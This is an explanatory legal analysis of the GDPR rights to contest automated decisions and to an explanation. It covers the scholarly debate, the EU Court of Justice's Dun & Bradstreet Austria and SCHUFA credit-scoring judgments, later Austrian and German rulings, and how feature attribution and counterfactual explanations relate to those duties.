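# The right to contest automated decisions, the right to an explanation, and what attribution tools can show

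## What it means to contest a decision and to have it explained

Lenders, employers and public agencies use software to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, sometimes without anyone reviewing the individual case. A person turned down by such a system may have two legal claims against the organisation behind it. A right to an explanation is a claim to learn how the organisation reached its decision. A right to contest is a claim to challenge that decision before someone who must reconsider it and can change it. The European Union explicitly included the right to contest in its 2016 data protection law, but lawyers argued for years about whether the law also contained a right to an explanation.

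In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines an algorithm rejecting a woman's loan application. The lender tells her the reasons were a thin credit history and too much debt for her income. She can still ask four things, which are less alike than they seem.

The applicant may have four questions. The first is why the system refused her, and the lender's letter gives some explanation. The second is whether the refusal was correct. The system may have counted a debt that she paid off last year, or the figures may be right and the rule unlawful. The letter does not help her find out, because she can neither see the figures nor compare herself with other applicants. The third is what she could change. Researchers call an answer to this recourse, such as paying down her credit card and applying again in six months. Recourse assumes that the present decision is correct, so a lender can give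 excellent advice even after a mistaken refusal. The fourth is who will reconsider the decision. She needs a person or a body with the power to reverse it, which no fact about the model can provide.

Stewart adds that a person who contests a decision directs the inquiry herself, whereas in an explanation the organisation gives information to her and chooses what to include.

### What the GDPR provides

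The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing of personal data. The corresponding role in the EU's later AI Act is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. A lender that runs its own scoring software is both controller and deployer.

Articles 13 to 15 address the question of why a decision was made. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to notify people about the processing, whether it collects the data from them or from another source. Article 15 gives people a right of access on request. All three use the same wording on automated decisions. At least for decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, the controller must disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and state the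 significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person.

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision if it is about them, rests "solely on automated processing", and produces legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit can. A decision that meets all three conditions is a solely automated decision. Token human involvement probably does not take a decision outside the article, because the European data protection authorities, in draft guidelines of 2017, wanted oversight by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". Scholars disagree about whether Article 22(1) forbids solely automated decisions from the outset or only lets people object to them. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, reads it as a prohibition, arguing that controllers should not benefit from people's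 inaction.

Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender would probably rely on contract or consent. In those cases, Article 22(3) gives the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express her point of view, and "contest the decision". When a law authorises the decision, the GDPR leaves the safeguards to that law and lists none, so whether someone refused a public benefit has a right to contest the decision may depend on a national statute. Sarra's explanation for this gap is that people can already go to court in such cases, so another forum would have been unnecessary.

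Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the individual decision. Recitals are the numbered statements that precede the articles and set out their purpose. This one repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. None of these provisions mentions recourse.

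### The quarrel over a right to an explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a machine-learning audience that the GDPR would create a right to an explanation. The claim spread, though they offered little argument for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed the claim in 2017 in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

Their argument depends on two distinctions. The first is between an explanation of how a system works in general, such as the kinds of data it considers and the shape of its decision tree, and an explanation of one particular decision, such as the weight each item carried for this applicant. The second is whether the explanation comes before or after the decision, since only the general kind is possible beforehand. They thought the public had in mind an account of a particular decision after the fact. They looked for a binding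 right to such an account in three places and did not find one.

Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. Wachter and colleagues think the omission was deliberate, and they cite the drafting history. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed including an explanation among the binding safeguards. In 2014 the Council proposed moving it to a recital, and the final text followed the Council. This history is strong evidence that Article 22(3) does not itself grant a right to an explanation. It is much weaker evidence that legislators wanted no such right anywhere in the regulation, since negotiators drop clauses for many reasons, including that another article already covers the point. The recital is also unclear. In Parliament's draft, the phrase "such assessment" referred to a human's assessment, so the recital may have meant that the human reviewer would explain the new decision.

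They argue that Articles 13 and 14 do not give people a right to have a specific decision explained, because the controller has to notify people around the time it obtains their data. No decision exists yet, so the controller can only describe the system in general.

Article 15 is harder for Wachter and colleagues to reconcile with their argument, because a person may ask for access after the refusal. They rely on the identical wording, noting that "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects and that the German text refers to intended ones. They also point out that under the previous law, the Data Protection Directive of 1995, national authorities had mostly required information about how a system worked in general. They concede that the wording alone is not conclusive, and that courts might one day interpret the "suitable measures" demanded by Article 22(3) to include an explanation.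 They believed the GDPR instead granted a more modest "right to be informed".

Selbst and Powles replied later the same year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that the debate had focused on Article 22 and Recital 71 and neglected the binding text of Articles 13 to 15. The 1995 directive gave people "knowledge of the logic involved", while the GDPR gives them *meaningful* information about it, and a court should assume that the added word changes the meaning. Selbst and Powles propose that information is meaningful when the person can use it, above all to exercise her other rights. A refused applicant should at least understand enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim, or to contest the decision under Article 22(3).

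They also dispute the distinction between system and decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. A complete account of the system, together with the applicant's data, is therefore enough to determine her result, and the controller has no separate set of rules for her case to withhold.

The argument from determinism holds for a scorecard with published points, but it proves less than Selbst and Powles want. Neither side thinks that the GDPR demands a complete account of the system, and a partial account can easily fail to explain an individual decision. Selbst and Powles give an example: a typical applicant can learn a good deal from a list of how much each factor matters on average, but an unusual applicant learns nothing from it. They answer that such a list would not be meaningful *to her*, because the right belongs to the individual.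 That is a good answer, but it depends on the meaning of "meaningful" and no longer on determinism. They also allowed that systems with randomised outputs might some day find a use. Large language models, which usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, are now a common example.

The timing argument is weaker than the one about Article 22. It works for a notice that the controller sends before any decision. The shared wording is not enough to extend it to Article 15, because the same words can call for different information when someone asks about a refusal that has already happened. The argument from "envisaged consequences" has some force, but it applies only to that phrase. Selbst and Powles object that practice under the 1995 directive amounts to non-binding interpretations from two countries, Germany and Austria, of a law that the GDPR replaced.

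The official draft guidelines of 2017 described Article 15 as a more general form of oversight than a right to an explanation of a particular decision, but they also stated that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". These positions are hard to reconcile, because someone may know how a controller's system works in general without knowing on what basis it refused her.

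So Wachter and colleagues seem to have been right about Article 22(3) taken by itself, and Selbst and Powles seem to have read Article 15 better. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the matter in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, which tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision. The commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* notes that the judgment excluded in-depth technical disclosure.

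### Contesting as the right that sets the measure

If information is meaningful when it helps a person contest a decision, then the right to contest determines how much information the controller must provide. Two other scholars start from this premise.

Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions*, lists four things a person would need in order to contest a decision: the data used, the norms the system embodies, the context and further implications of the decision, and the actors accountable for it. The list does not include a description of the model's mechanics. The norms matter most for the refused applicant. She can argue that a rule such as "Applicants with less than two years of credit history are too risky" is wrong, or that it does not fit her, without knowing how the software computes it.

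In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), Bayamlıoğlu treats contesting as the core remedy and derives two layers of transparency from it. The first is information a person can read and understand for herself, which Articles 13 to 15 supply. This layer is limited because some systems are too complex and full disclosure could expose business secrets or let people game the system. The second layer makes up for these limits with interpretable design, outside oversight and expert scrutiny of the algorithm. Somebody other than the applicant may therefore hold part of the explanation on her behalf. This is realistic for complicated models, but it requires her to trust an institution about the part she wanted to see for herself.

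Sarra argues from the structure of Article 22(3), which lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting separately, that contesting must mean more than getting a human to look or voicing disagreement. Otherwise the right to contest would achieve very little, whether the applicant asked for a human first or contested straight away. If she asks for a human first and the human confirms the refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the controller could argue that Article 22 has ceased to apply and that she has lost her right to contest. If she contests straight away, nothing in the text obviously stops the controller from handling the dispute with a second automated system. She could contest that system's decision in turn, and so on until she thinks of asking for a human.

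Sarra resolves the puzzle by ranking the safeguards. Contesting ranks highest and includes the others, so a person who has used a lesser safeguard can still contest the decision. The term goes back to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the point when the parties fixed the terms of a dispute for judgment. Sarra takes three requirements from that tradition: a hearing, a chance to bring evidence, and a decision-maker who is equally distant from both sides. It follows that contesting requires an explanation, even though Article 22(3) does not mention one, because a person who does not know the reasons for a decision can only complain about it, not contest it.

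The first half of this argument is persuasive. Lawyers generally assume that separate items in a list mean different things, and no one can have intended that asking for help would destroy the stronger right. The second half depends heavily on the meaning of one verb. Sarra admits that neither the recitals nor the official guidelines spell out what contesting involves, and it is hard to see how a lender's own complaints department could be impartial between the lender and the applicant. But the step from contesting to explanation doesn't depend on the Roman history, only on the premise that a right should be usable.

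### Designs for a right to contest

Article 22(3) specifies no deadline, no form of complaint and no grounds for a successful challenge. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, treat those gaps as choices that any legislature has to make. Writing for an American audience, they argue for an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide audits and risk assessments that US proposals for governing AI have concentrated on. Due process is the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. Extending it to private lenders and employers is a large step, but they argue that it fits a long tradition of due process theory.

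*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out definitions that sort the possible designs for a right to contest along two axes. The first axis separates rules from standards. A contestation *rule* specifies in advance what notice the person gets, how she complains, and how soon the organisation must answer. A contestation *standard* declares only that there is a right to contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. The second axis separates procedural designs, which give her a process, from substantive ones, which also give her grounds on which she can win, such as a right to accurate data or to equal treatment. Combining the two axes gives four archetypes.

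By these definitions, the GDPR's text alone creates a standard, and a mostly procedural one. A standard can adapt to different settings, such as hospitals and banks, but the first people to use it must litigate to learn what it requires, and a large controller can afford that more easily than a refused applicant can. A detailed rule spares the applicant that uncertainty, though it may fit badly when the technology changes. If the right to contest is purely procedural, she may get a prompt and courteous review but still have no ground that would require the reviewer to reverse the decision.

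### What each right lacks alone

An explanation does not oblige anyone to change a decision. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, truthfully and in full, that it refused her because of a debt she has already repaid. She now knows the decision is wrong, but it stands unless she can use some other right to change it. Stewart lists several ways in which contesting a decision can fail, and an explanation fixes only the first, which is that the person does not know the reasons. She may instead know the reasons but have no means to verify them, have evidence but no forum, find a forum that applies no clear standards, or win and see no correction follow.

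The explanation is also a small part of the procedure. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises a model by Lyons and colleagues that has these steps, in order: the decision, notice of the decision, notice that it can be contested, an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge, and a review. Before any of that, someone has to decide who may contest, what they may contest, who is accountable and what kind of review applies.

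Conversely, a challenge is weak without information about the decision. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision *effectively*, and they list insufficient information about the system among its limits. An applicant who knows only that she scored too low can say that she is a reliable borrower, but not where the lender went wrong. Landau and colleagues add that individual challenges can expose errors affecting many people. An organisation loses this benefit when its applicants lack the information to identify errors.

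Stewart tried to measure how much information matters by coding 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 according to the evidence the challengers obtained. Challengers succeeded in one of the 11 concluded cases in which they obtained none, and in 101 of the 109 in which they obtained some or all of it. This gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of access. Only 11 concluded cases were without access, one person did all the coding, and, as Stewart stresses, cases that reach a court or a regulator are unusual. The coding probably also widens the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers who could state a specific, testable claim about the system as having partial access and those who could make only general claims as having none, which put some of the weaker cases in the group without access.

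By contrast, in six cases in the set concerning online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithm and still lost, because Section 230, an American statute, shields platforms from liability. Access to evidence does not help a challenger who has no legal ground to win on. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, using a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud as the example. The experts stressed that explaining and contesting make each other more effective, but that neither achieves much where the policy behind the system conflicts with trustworthy use.

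### Ways of finding out what a model did

All this assumes that the controller can say why its model refused the applicant. It can read the reason directly from a short scorecard, but it needs tools to explain a larger model, and these tools explain different things. Engineers distinguish *global* explanations, which describe a system's overall behaviour, from *local* ones, which concern a single output. Wachter and colleagues made roughly the same distinction between system and decision.

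Feature attribution is a local method that assigns each of a model's inputs a number for its contribution to one particular output. With it, the lender could report that the applicant's short credit history lowered her score by 40 points and her debts lowered it by 25. These numbers are often based on the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the output across all the orders in which the features could be added. The widely used SHAP tool is built on Shapley values.

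A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision, for instance that the applicant would have received the loan with €3,000 less debt. This form naturally suits recourse. It can also support a challenge if the lender got that input wrong or the law forbids the lender to use it. Stewart would let applicants generate this evidence themselves by submitting altered inputs and seeing whether the outcome changes, without any right to see inside the model.

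Attributions and counterfactuals need only a model's inputs and outputs, but researchers can also use methods that examine the activity inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on this internal activity to test whether it contains some piece of information, such as an applicant's sex, which may not appear on the application form. If the probe succeeds, the information is available inside the model, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the internal activity, for example by erasing whatever encodes sex, and see whether the output changes.

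An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used. A merely plausible explanation gives reasons that sound right for this kind of refusal. An unfaithful explanation is bad advice for an applicant seeking recourse. It may be worse for an applicant challenging the decision, because she can use her one appeal to rebut a reason that played no part in it, while the actual reason goes unexamined.

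A faithful explanation does not make a decision correct, either. Lenders could often build several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. An applicant could learn from a perfectly faithful explanation why the lender's model rejected her, without learning that another model, just as good by the lender's own measure, would have approved the loan.

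## A refused phone contract: the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. A credit bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her automatically, and the operator concluded that she was not creditworthy. She tried to find out why, and her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judgment of 27 February 2025 in which the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

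### An order that nobody enforced

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court held that CK could not understand from this how the bureau had arrived at her score. It gave the bureau two weeks to explain the logic or to justify its refusal.

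The bureau sent CK nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city declined because it thought the bureau had disclosed enough. She appealed to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the city's administrative court. The court considered that the city had exceeded its powers, since an enforcing authority must carry out a judgment and may not reconsider it. But an Austrian enforcement order must specify the required act so exactly that there can be no doubt whether the debtor has performed it, and "meaningful information about the logic involved" is not that exact. The court therefore appointed a university professor to turn the phrase into a list.

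The expert decided that CK needed at least four things:

- the data about her that the bureau had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the number the bureau had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same number

The formula had to produce CK's actual score when her own numbers were entered. The bureau also had to state the neighbouring ranges for each factor, so that she could see where a different age or address would have started to count for more or less. The expert set further requirements for checking whether the bureau was telling the truth. The bureau had to list the people it had scored by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, at least 100 of them, and document either all these cases or a sample of 25 or more chosen by the court. If doubts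 remained, an expert was to get access to the bureau's systems.

The bureau's account was suspect because it described CK's credit standing as very good, yet the operator had refused her a €10-a-month phone contract because of the bureau's assessment. The Vienna court thought it highly probable that the account was false. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how much information a person can demand under Article 15 and whether she must be able to verify it.

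### How the Court got from contesting to explaining

The Court of Justice of the European Union began with the word "meaningful", which varies between the language versions of the GDPR. The French and Dutch words suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important, while the German and English words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also noted that the Czech and Polish texts use words for "logic" that translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that Article 15(1)(h), the clause on automated decisions, covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a particular result. Under Article 12, the controller must present this information concisely and in plain language.

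The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the clause. It held that, for a solely automated decision, the main purpose of this information is to let the person effectively express her point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). Those rights would not fully protect her if she could not understand the reasons for the decision *before* using them. The Court also cited Recital 71, which says that safeguards "should" include an explanation, and wrote that the person "must" have a right to one. Article 15 is still the binding basis for what the Court called "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

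This is close to what Selbst and Powles proposed in 2017. The Court agreed with Wachter and colleagues that Articles 13 to 15 should be read together, but did not accept that Article 15 therefore excludes individual results.

The level of detail in an explanation should therefore depend on the challenge. Someone who suspects an error in her file needs to see the data, while someone who thinks her address should not count against her needs to know whether it did, and roughly how much. CK needed the bureau to explain how a very good score was consistent with a refusal. The Court did not distinguish between challenges in this way, and its demand for brevity makes this harder to achieve, since a controller trying to keep its letter short may leave out the details that would expose an error.

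### What the bureau has to disclose

The Court ruled that a controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The controller cannot merely hand over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It must give an explanation even when the system is complex.

Under the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition seems harmless, because explaining a procedure for using data requires saying how it uses them.

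The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. According to the Court, the general right of access in Article 15 lets her check her personal data and the credit profile that the bureau sent to the operator. If that profile differed from the result that the bureau reported to her, the bureau must also explain the difference and how it obtained the actual result, and an explanation of some other calculation is not enough.

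The Court was less clear about how CK could check whether the account she received was true. An Advocate General gives the Court a non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) proposed that the information should let a person verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He said it should include the criteria and their weighting, and that anonymised examples of similar cases might help. The Court adopted the opinion's phrase about a genuine right to an explanation but did not repeat the verification test. CK is therefore entitled to a true account but has no express right to the material she would need to test it.

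### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to resolve every conflict between access and secrecy.

The Court instead ruled that if a controller thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body, rather than the controller, weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part of it. The decision cannot leave the person with no information at all.

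The Vienna court had already recognised that if only the judge sees the formula, the judge can check whether the explanation is accurate, but the person may not have the details she needs to argue her case. This arrangement resembles Bayamlıoğlu's second layer of transparency, in which somebody else examines the system on her behalf. It could work well for uncovering a false explanation, but it works less well for an objection that only she would think of, such as that the bureau's data about her neighbourhood are out of date.

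### Weights, attributions and counterfactuals

The Court named only one kind of output that might be suitable. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This permits a national court to accept such information but does not create a universal duty to provide it, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer-law commentary, presents it as part of what a controller must explain. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal comment, calls it a good method and links it to the literature on counterfactual explanations.

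An invented scorecard shows how the candidates differ. Suppose a bureau awards up to 25 points each for age, address and payment record, and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant gets 20 for her age, 5 for her address and 20 for her payment record, for a total of 45, so she is refused. The average applicant gets 20, 15 and 20, for a total of 55.

A list of weights could accurately show her that the three factors count equally, but it would be useless here because it would not reveal that her address earned 5 points out of 25. The bureau gave CK roughly this kind of information. The full table of points and her own data would be much better, since she could recalculate the score herself. The table is a kind of formula, but a simple one, and a short explanation could probably make it acceptable under the judgment. For scorecards this simple, the Vienna expert's demands are similar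 to the Court's requirements. A model with thousands of interacting parameters has no such table, and an unusual applicant learns nothing from average weights, as Selbst and Powles noted.

Feature attribution addresses the individual result. Relative to the average applicant, the Shapley values are 0 for her age, −10 for her address and 0 for her payment record, which add up to the gap between the average score of 55 and her 45. She can see from them that her address is the problem. This looks like a good fit for an explanation "of the result", at least when the bureau also plainly describes the procedure and the cut-off. The values are exact when the score is a simple sum, but for a complex model a separate method calculates them afterwards. The Court did not discuss the technical question of whether such values describe what the model "actually applied".

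The bureau could tell her that an address worth 12 points would have raised her score to 52 and got her the contract. Anyone with access to the model can check this counterfactual by rerunning it with the new address. But it is equally true that a perfect payment record would have raised her score to exactly 50. If the bureau mentions only the payment record, she may never find out that her address counted against her, which she may want to challenge. (Whether counterfactuals help a challenge more generally depends on evidence about wrong decisions, discussed later.) Since the Court also requires that she can understand which of her data the bureau used, one counterfactual alone should not be enough, even if it is clear.

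The safest answer to a request would therefore combine the data used, their effect on this person's score and the points at which a change would have altered the result. Those points are very close to the neighbouring ranges that the Vienna expert had asked for. Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* pairs global explanations, given before a decision, with local ones given after it. The judgment seems to require elements of both after the decision, because it covers the mechanism as well as the result.

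### What followed in Austria

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. No final ruling in the case appears to have been published. Other Austrian cases show how the judgment has worked in practice, and German courts have begun to apply it.

Within two weeks, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the authority to which CK had first complained, wrote to the credit bureaus' trade association. It announced a high standard, under which answers had to address the individual case and a blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough. Bureaus that relied on trade secrets might have to submit them to the authority, and those that ignored their duties risked fines.

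On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another person's complaint. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the bureau had answered the complainant's request in 2018 with three pages and had denied making any automated decisions. It emerged during the proceedings that the bureau had given requesting companies a score of 2.02, meaning very good creditworthiness, although it had earlier claimed to hold no specific scoring data on the complainant. The bureau invoked trade secrets but never specified which information was secret, despite repeated requests from the court. The court rejected this defence and gave the bureau four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied. This was very likely the same bureau as in CK's case, because both had merged with another company on 29 September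 2021.

This is encouraging for applicants, because a controller that refuses to submit its secrets for balancing can lose the protection it claims. But the order took nearly six and a half years from the complaint in December 2018.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, narrowed the duty to explain on 11 June 2026. A man had asked a credit bureau for information in 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019. Such companies check scores when they decide whether to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The Federal Administrative Court thought this was enough to require an explanation. The bureau objected that it should not have to explain a decision that it might have influenced "somehow, somewhere, at some time, perhaps".

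The supreme court agreed with the bureau and annulled the ruling. The duty under Article 15(1)(h) arises only if a concrete automated decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A score can itself count as such a decision if it played a decisive part in what another firm did. But the lower court had not established that the mail-order company had made any such decision about this man, and the possibility that it had was not enough. The supreme court had already taken this position in December 2025.

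CK would pass this test easily, because the operator told her that it was refusing her and why. A customer who never sees the option to pay by invoice would find it harder. He may need information from the bureau to discover that anyone made a decision about him, but he now has to point to a decision before he can get that information. He can still ask the bureau for his data and the names of those who received them, and then ask the retailer what it did. The complainant in the May 2025 case might have had the same difficulty, since PPC Land reports a very good score and mentions no refusal.

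### Information without a route to challenge

*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) argues that the judgment could calm people without helping them to contest anything. An earlier blog post by Metikoš made a related criticism, calling the ruling a Pyrrhic victory. Because the Court excluded highly technical information, the controller, which has an interest in avoiding blame, produces and selects the explanation. Some models are also hard to explain faithfully, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same model. In Metikoš's view, the GDPR therefore grants a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The balancing procedure may make this worse, because the authorities are already overburdened and controllers can use the procedure to delay.

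The claim about accuracy is too strong as a reading of the judgment, because an explanation of a procedure the bureau did not apply plainly fails the Court's test, and the Court told this bureau to explain the profiling it actually carried out. The criticism is more convincing as a prediction about practice. CK received an explanation that was probably false, and she could suspect this only because it happened to contradict the refusal. If the bureau had invented an equally false explanation of a bad score, she would have had nothing to check it against. The complaint about delay also has support, though most of the delay in the two Austrian credit cases came before the Court created the balancing procedure.

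Defenders of the ruling can reply that people cannot challenge reasons they do not know. Richard de la Tour wrote that the law can enable a person to express her view and challenge the result only by making the technical process intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* takes a modest version of this position, describing disclosure to an authority as a first step in a traditionally secretive industry, though consumers still cannot demand the scoring method directly.

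That reply justifies the right to an explanation but does not answer most of Metikoš's objection, because an explanation is only a precondition for a remedy. The Vienna court had asked only what information Article 15 requires and how that information relates to contesting a decision. It had not asked who must hear a challenge, by when, or on what grounds it should succeed, so the judgment does not settle those points. They would have been awkward for CK, because the bureau that had to explain the score was not the company that had refused her the phone contract.

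## A score made by one firm and used by another: SCHUFA

Few people in Germany get a loan, a phone contract or a flat without a check by SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) reports that about 11,000 companies can query this data. SCHUFA calculates the score, and a bank, shop or landlord decides what to do with it. This division of roles, which complicated CK's case, is routine in Germany.

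Blasek (2025) describes what this meant for a refused customer. The bank refused her because of her score but did not tell her how it came about. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it makes scores but would not explain the logic behind hers, arguing that it had made no automated decision. Each firm had a point, since the bank had seen only the finished score and SCHUFA, which could explain it, had not refused her. Banks also stress that they rarely consider the score alone. *Antworten auf Ihre Fragen zur SCHUFA*, a customer page from the German bank OLB, states that SCHUFA makes no credit decisions and that other data, such as income and assets, usually count too.

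### The EU Court treats the score as a decision

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the credit bureau, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one.

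The duties in Article 22 therefore extend to the bureau. Huertas concludes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the bureau and the lender each need an exception under Article 22(2), and that applicants must have the usual safeguards, including the right to contest.

This closes the gap, but it means that whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what another company later does with its score. SCHUFA could give two people the same score on the same day and have made a decision about only one of them. The applicant must therefore show how the bank used the score internally before she can get an explanation from SCHUFA.

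Many German courts made that difficult. Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the civil courts had mostly carried on with "business as usual" and found new arguments for their old case law. Germany's highest civil court ruled three weeks later.

### Four appeals that SCHUFA won

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against SCHUFA, numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the reasoning is almost identical in all four and only the facts differ.

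*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of every score it had given to companies about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table listed the probability that he would meet his obligations and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or the length of his credit history. SCHUFA also gave him a "base score" of 20.22 percent. The probabilities it had sent to the same bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter.

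He sued for an explanation of the calculation. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed that claim, but in October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly agreed with him. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is. It did not order SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court set aside every part of the Dresden ruling that went against SCHUFA and sent the four cases back. The Federal Court also found "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* too vague, so the claimants have to reword their requests.

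The Dresden court wrongly treated the effect of the score as irrelevant. The right to an explanation requires a solely automated decision that significantly affects the person. The Federal Court accepted that calculating the score is a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone, and that SCHUFA's statistical procedure is automated processing. But a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it decisively in dealing with a contract. The right to an explanation does not depend on whether the GDPR permitted the automated decision.

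This is why the court doubted that the base score is covered. SCHUFA says that it calculates this score only to inform consumers and never sends it to companies. If that is true, which the Dresden court now has to establish, no company can have relied on it. The base score was the one consumers knew best, because SCHUFA had offered it to them as a general guide since 2008, but they may have the weakest claim to an explanation of it.

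### What a claimant has to prove

The burden of proof remains with the claimant, but the Federal Court made it much lighter. EU law requires that people can enforce their rights in practice, and here the facts are spread among three parties, none of whom knows everything. A claimant therefore needs to plead, and if SCHUFA disputes it prove, only two things:

- SCHUFA sent a score about her to a company.
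- Around the same time, that company or an affiliated one made a decision to her disadvantage about entering into or carrying out a contract.

The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on this. The ruling expressly departs from the stricter requirements of six higher regional courts, including those in Munich, Hamm and Stuttgart. SCHUFA could point out that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court answered that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

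*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) calls this a reversal of the burden of proof. That probably goes too far, because SCHUFA only has to cast doubt on the presumption. It might do so by showing that the bank refused the applicant because of her income. SCHUFA would need the bank's help to show this, but the bank is SCHUFA's customer, and the applicant has no comparable access.

Commentators disagree about whether the ruling helps consumers. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, thinks it raises the hurdles, while Pfitzer thinks it lowers them. The hurdles are higher than in the Dresden court, which had required no harmful effect, but lower than in the six other courts, which had demanded more proof of one than most applicants could produce.

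Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right of self-determination into a means of limiting damage. The court's position has a basis in the text, because Article 15 guarantees information about the logic only for automated decisions. But the criticism is fair as a matter of policy. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year has good reason to check her score now, and the ruling gives her no right to have it explained.

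### What SCHUFA has to explain

If the score was decisive, SCHUFA's 2023 letter, which rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–", was not good enough. SCHUFA must also explain the criteria behind those ratings and how it weighs the types of data. It must address obviously puzzling results, such as the tenfold spread in the probabilities it sent to one bank. The limits set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also apply to this explanation.

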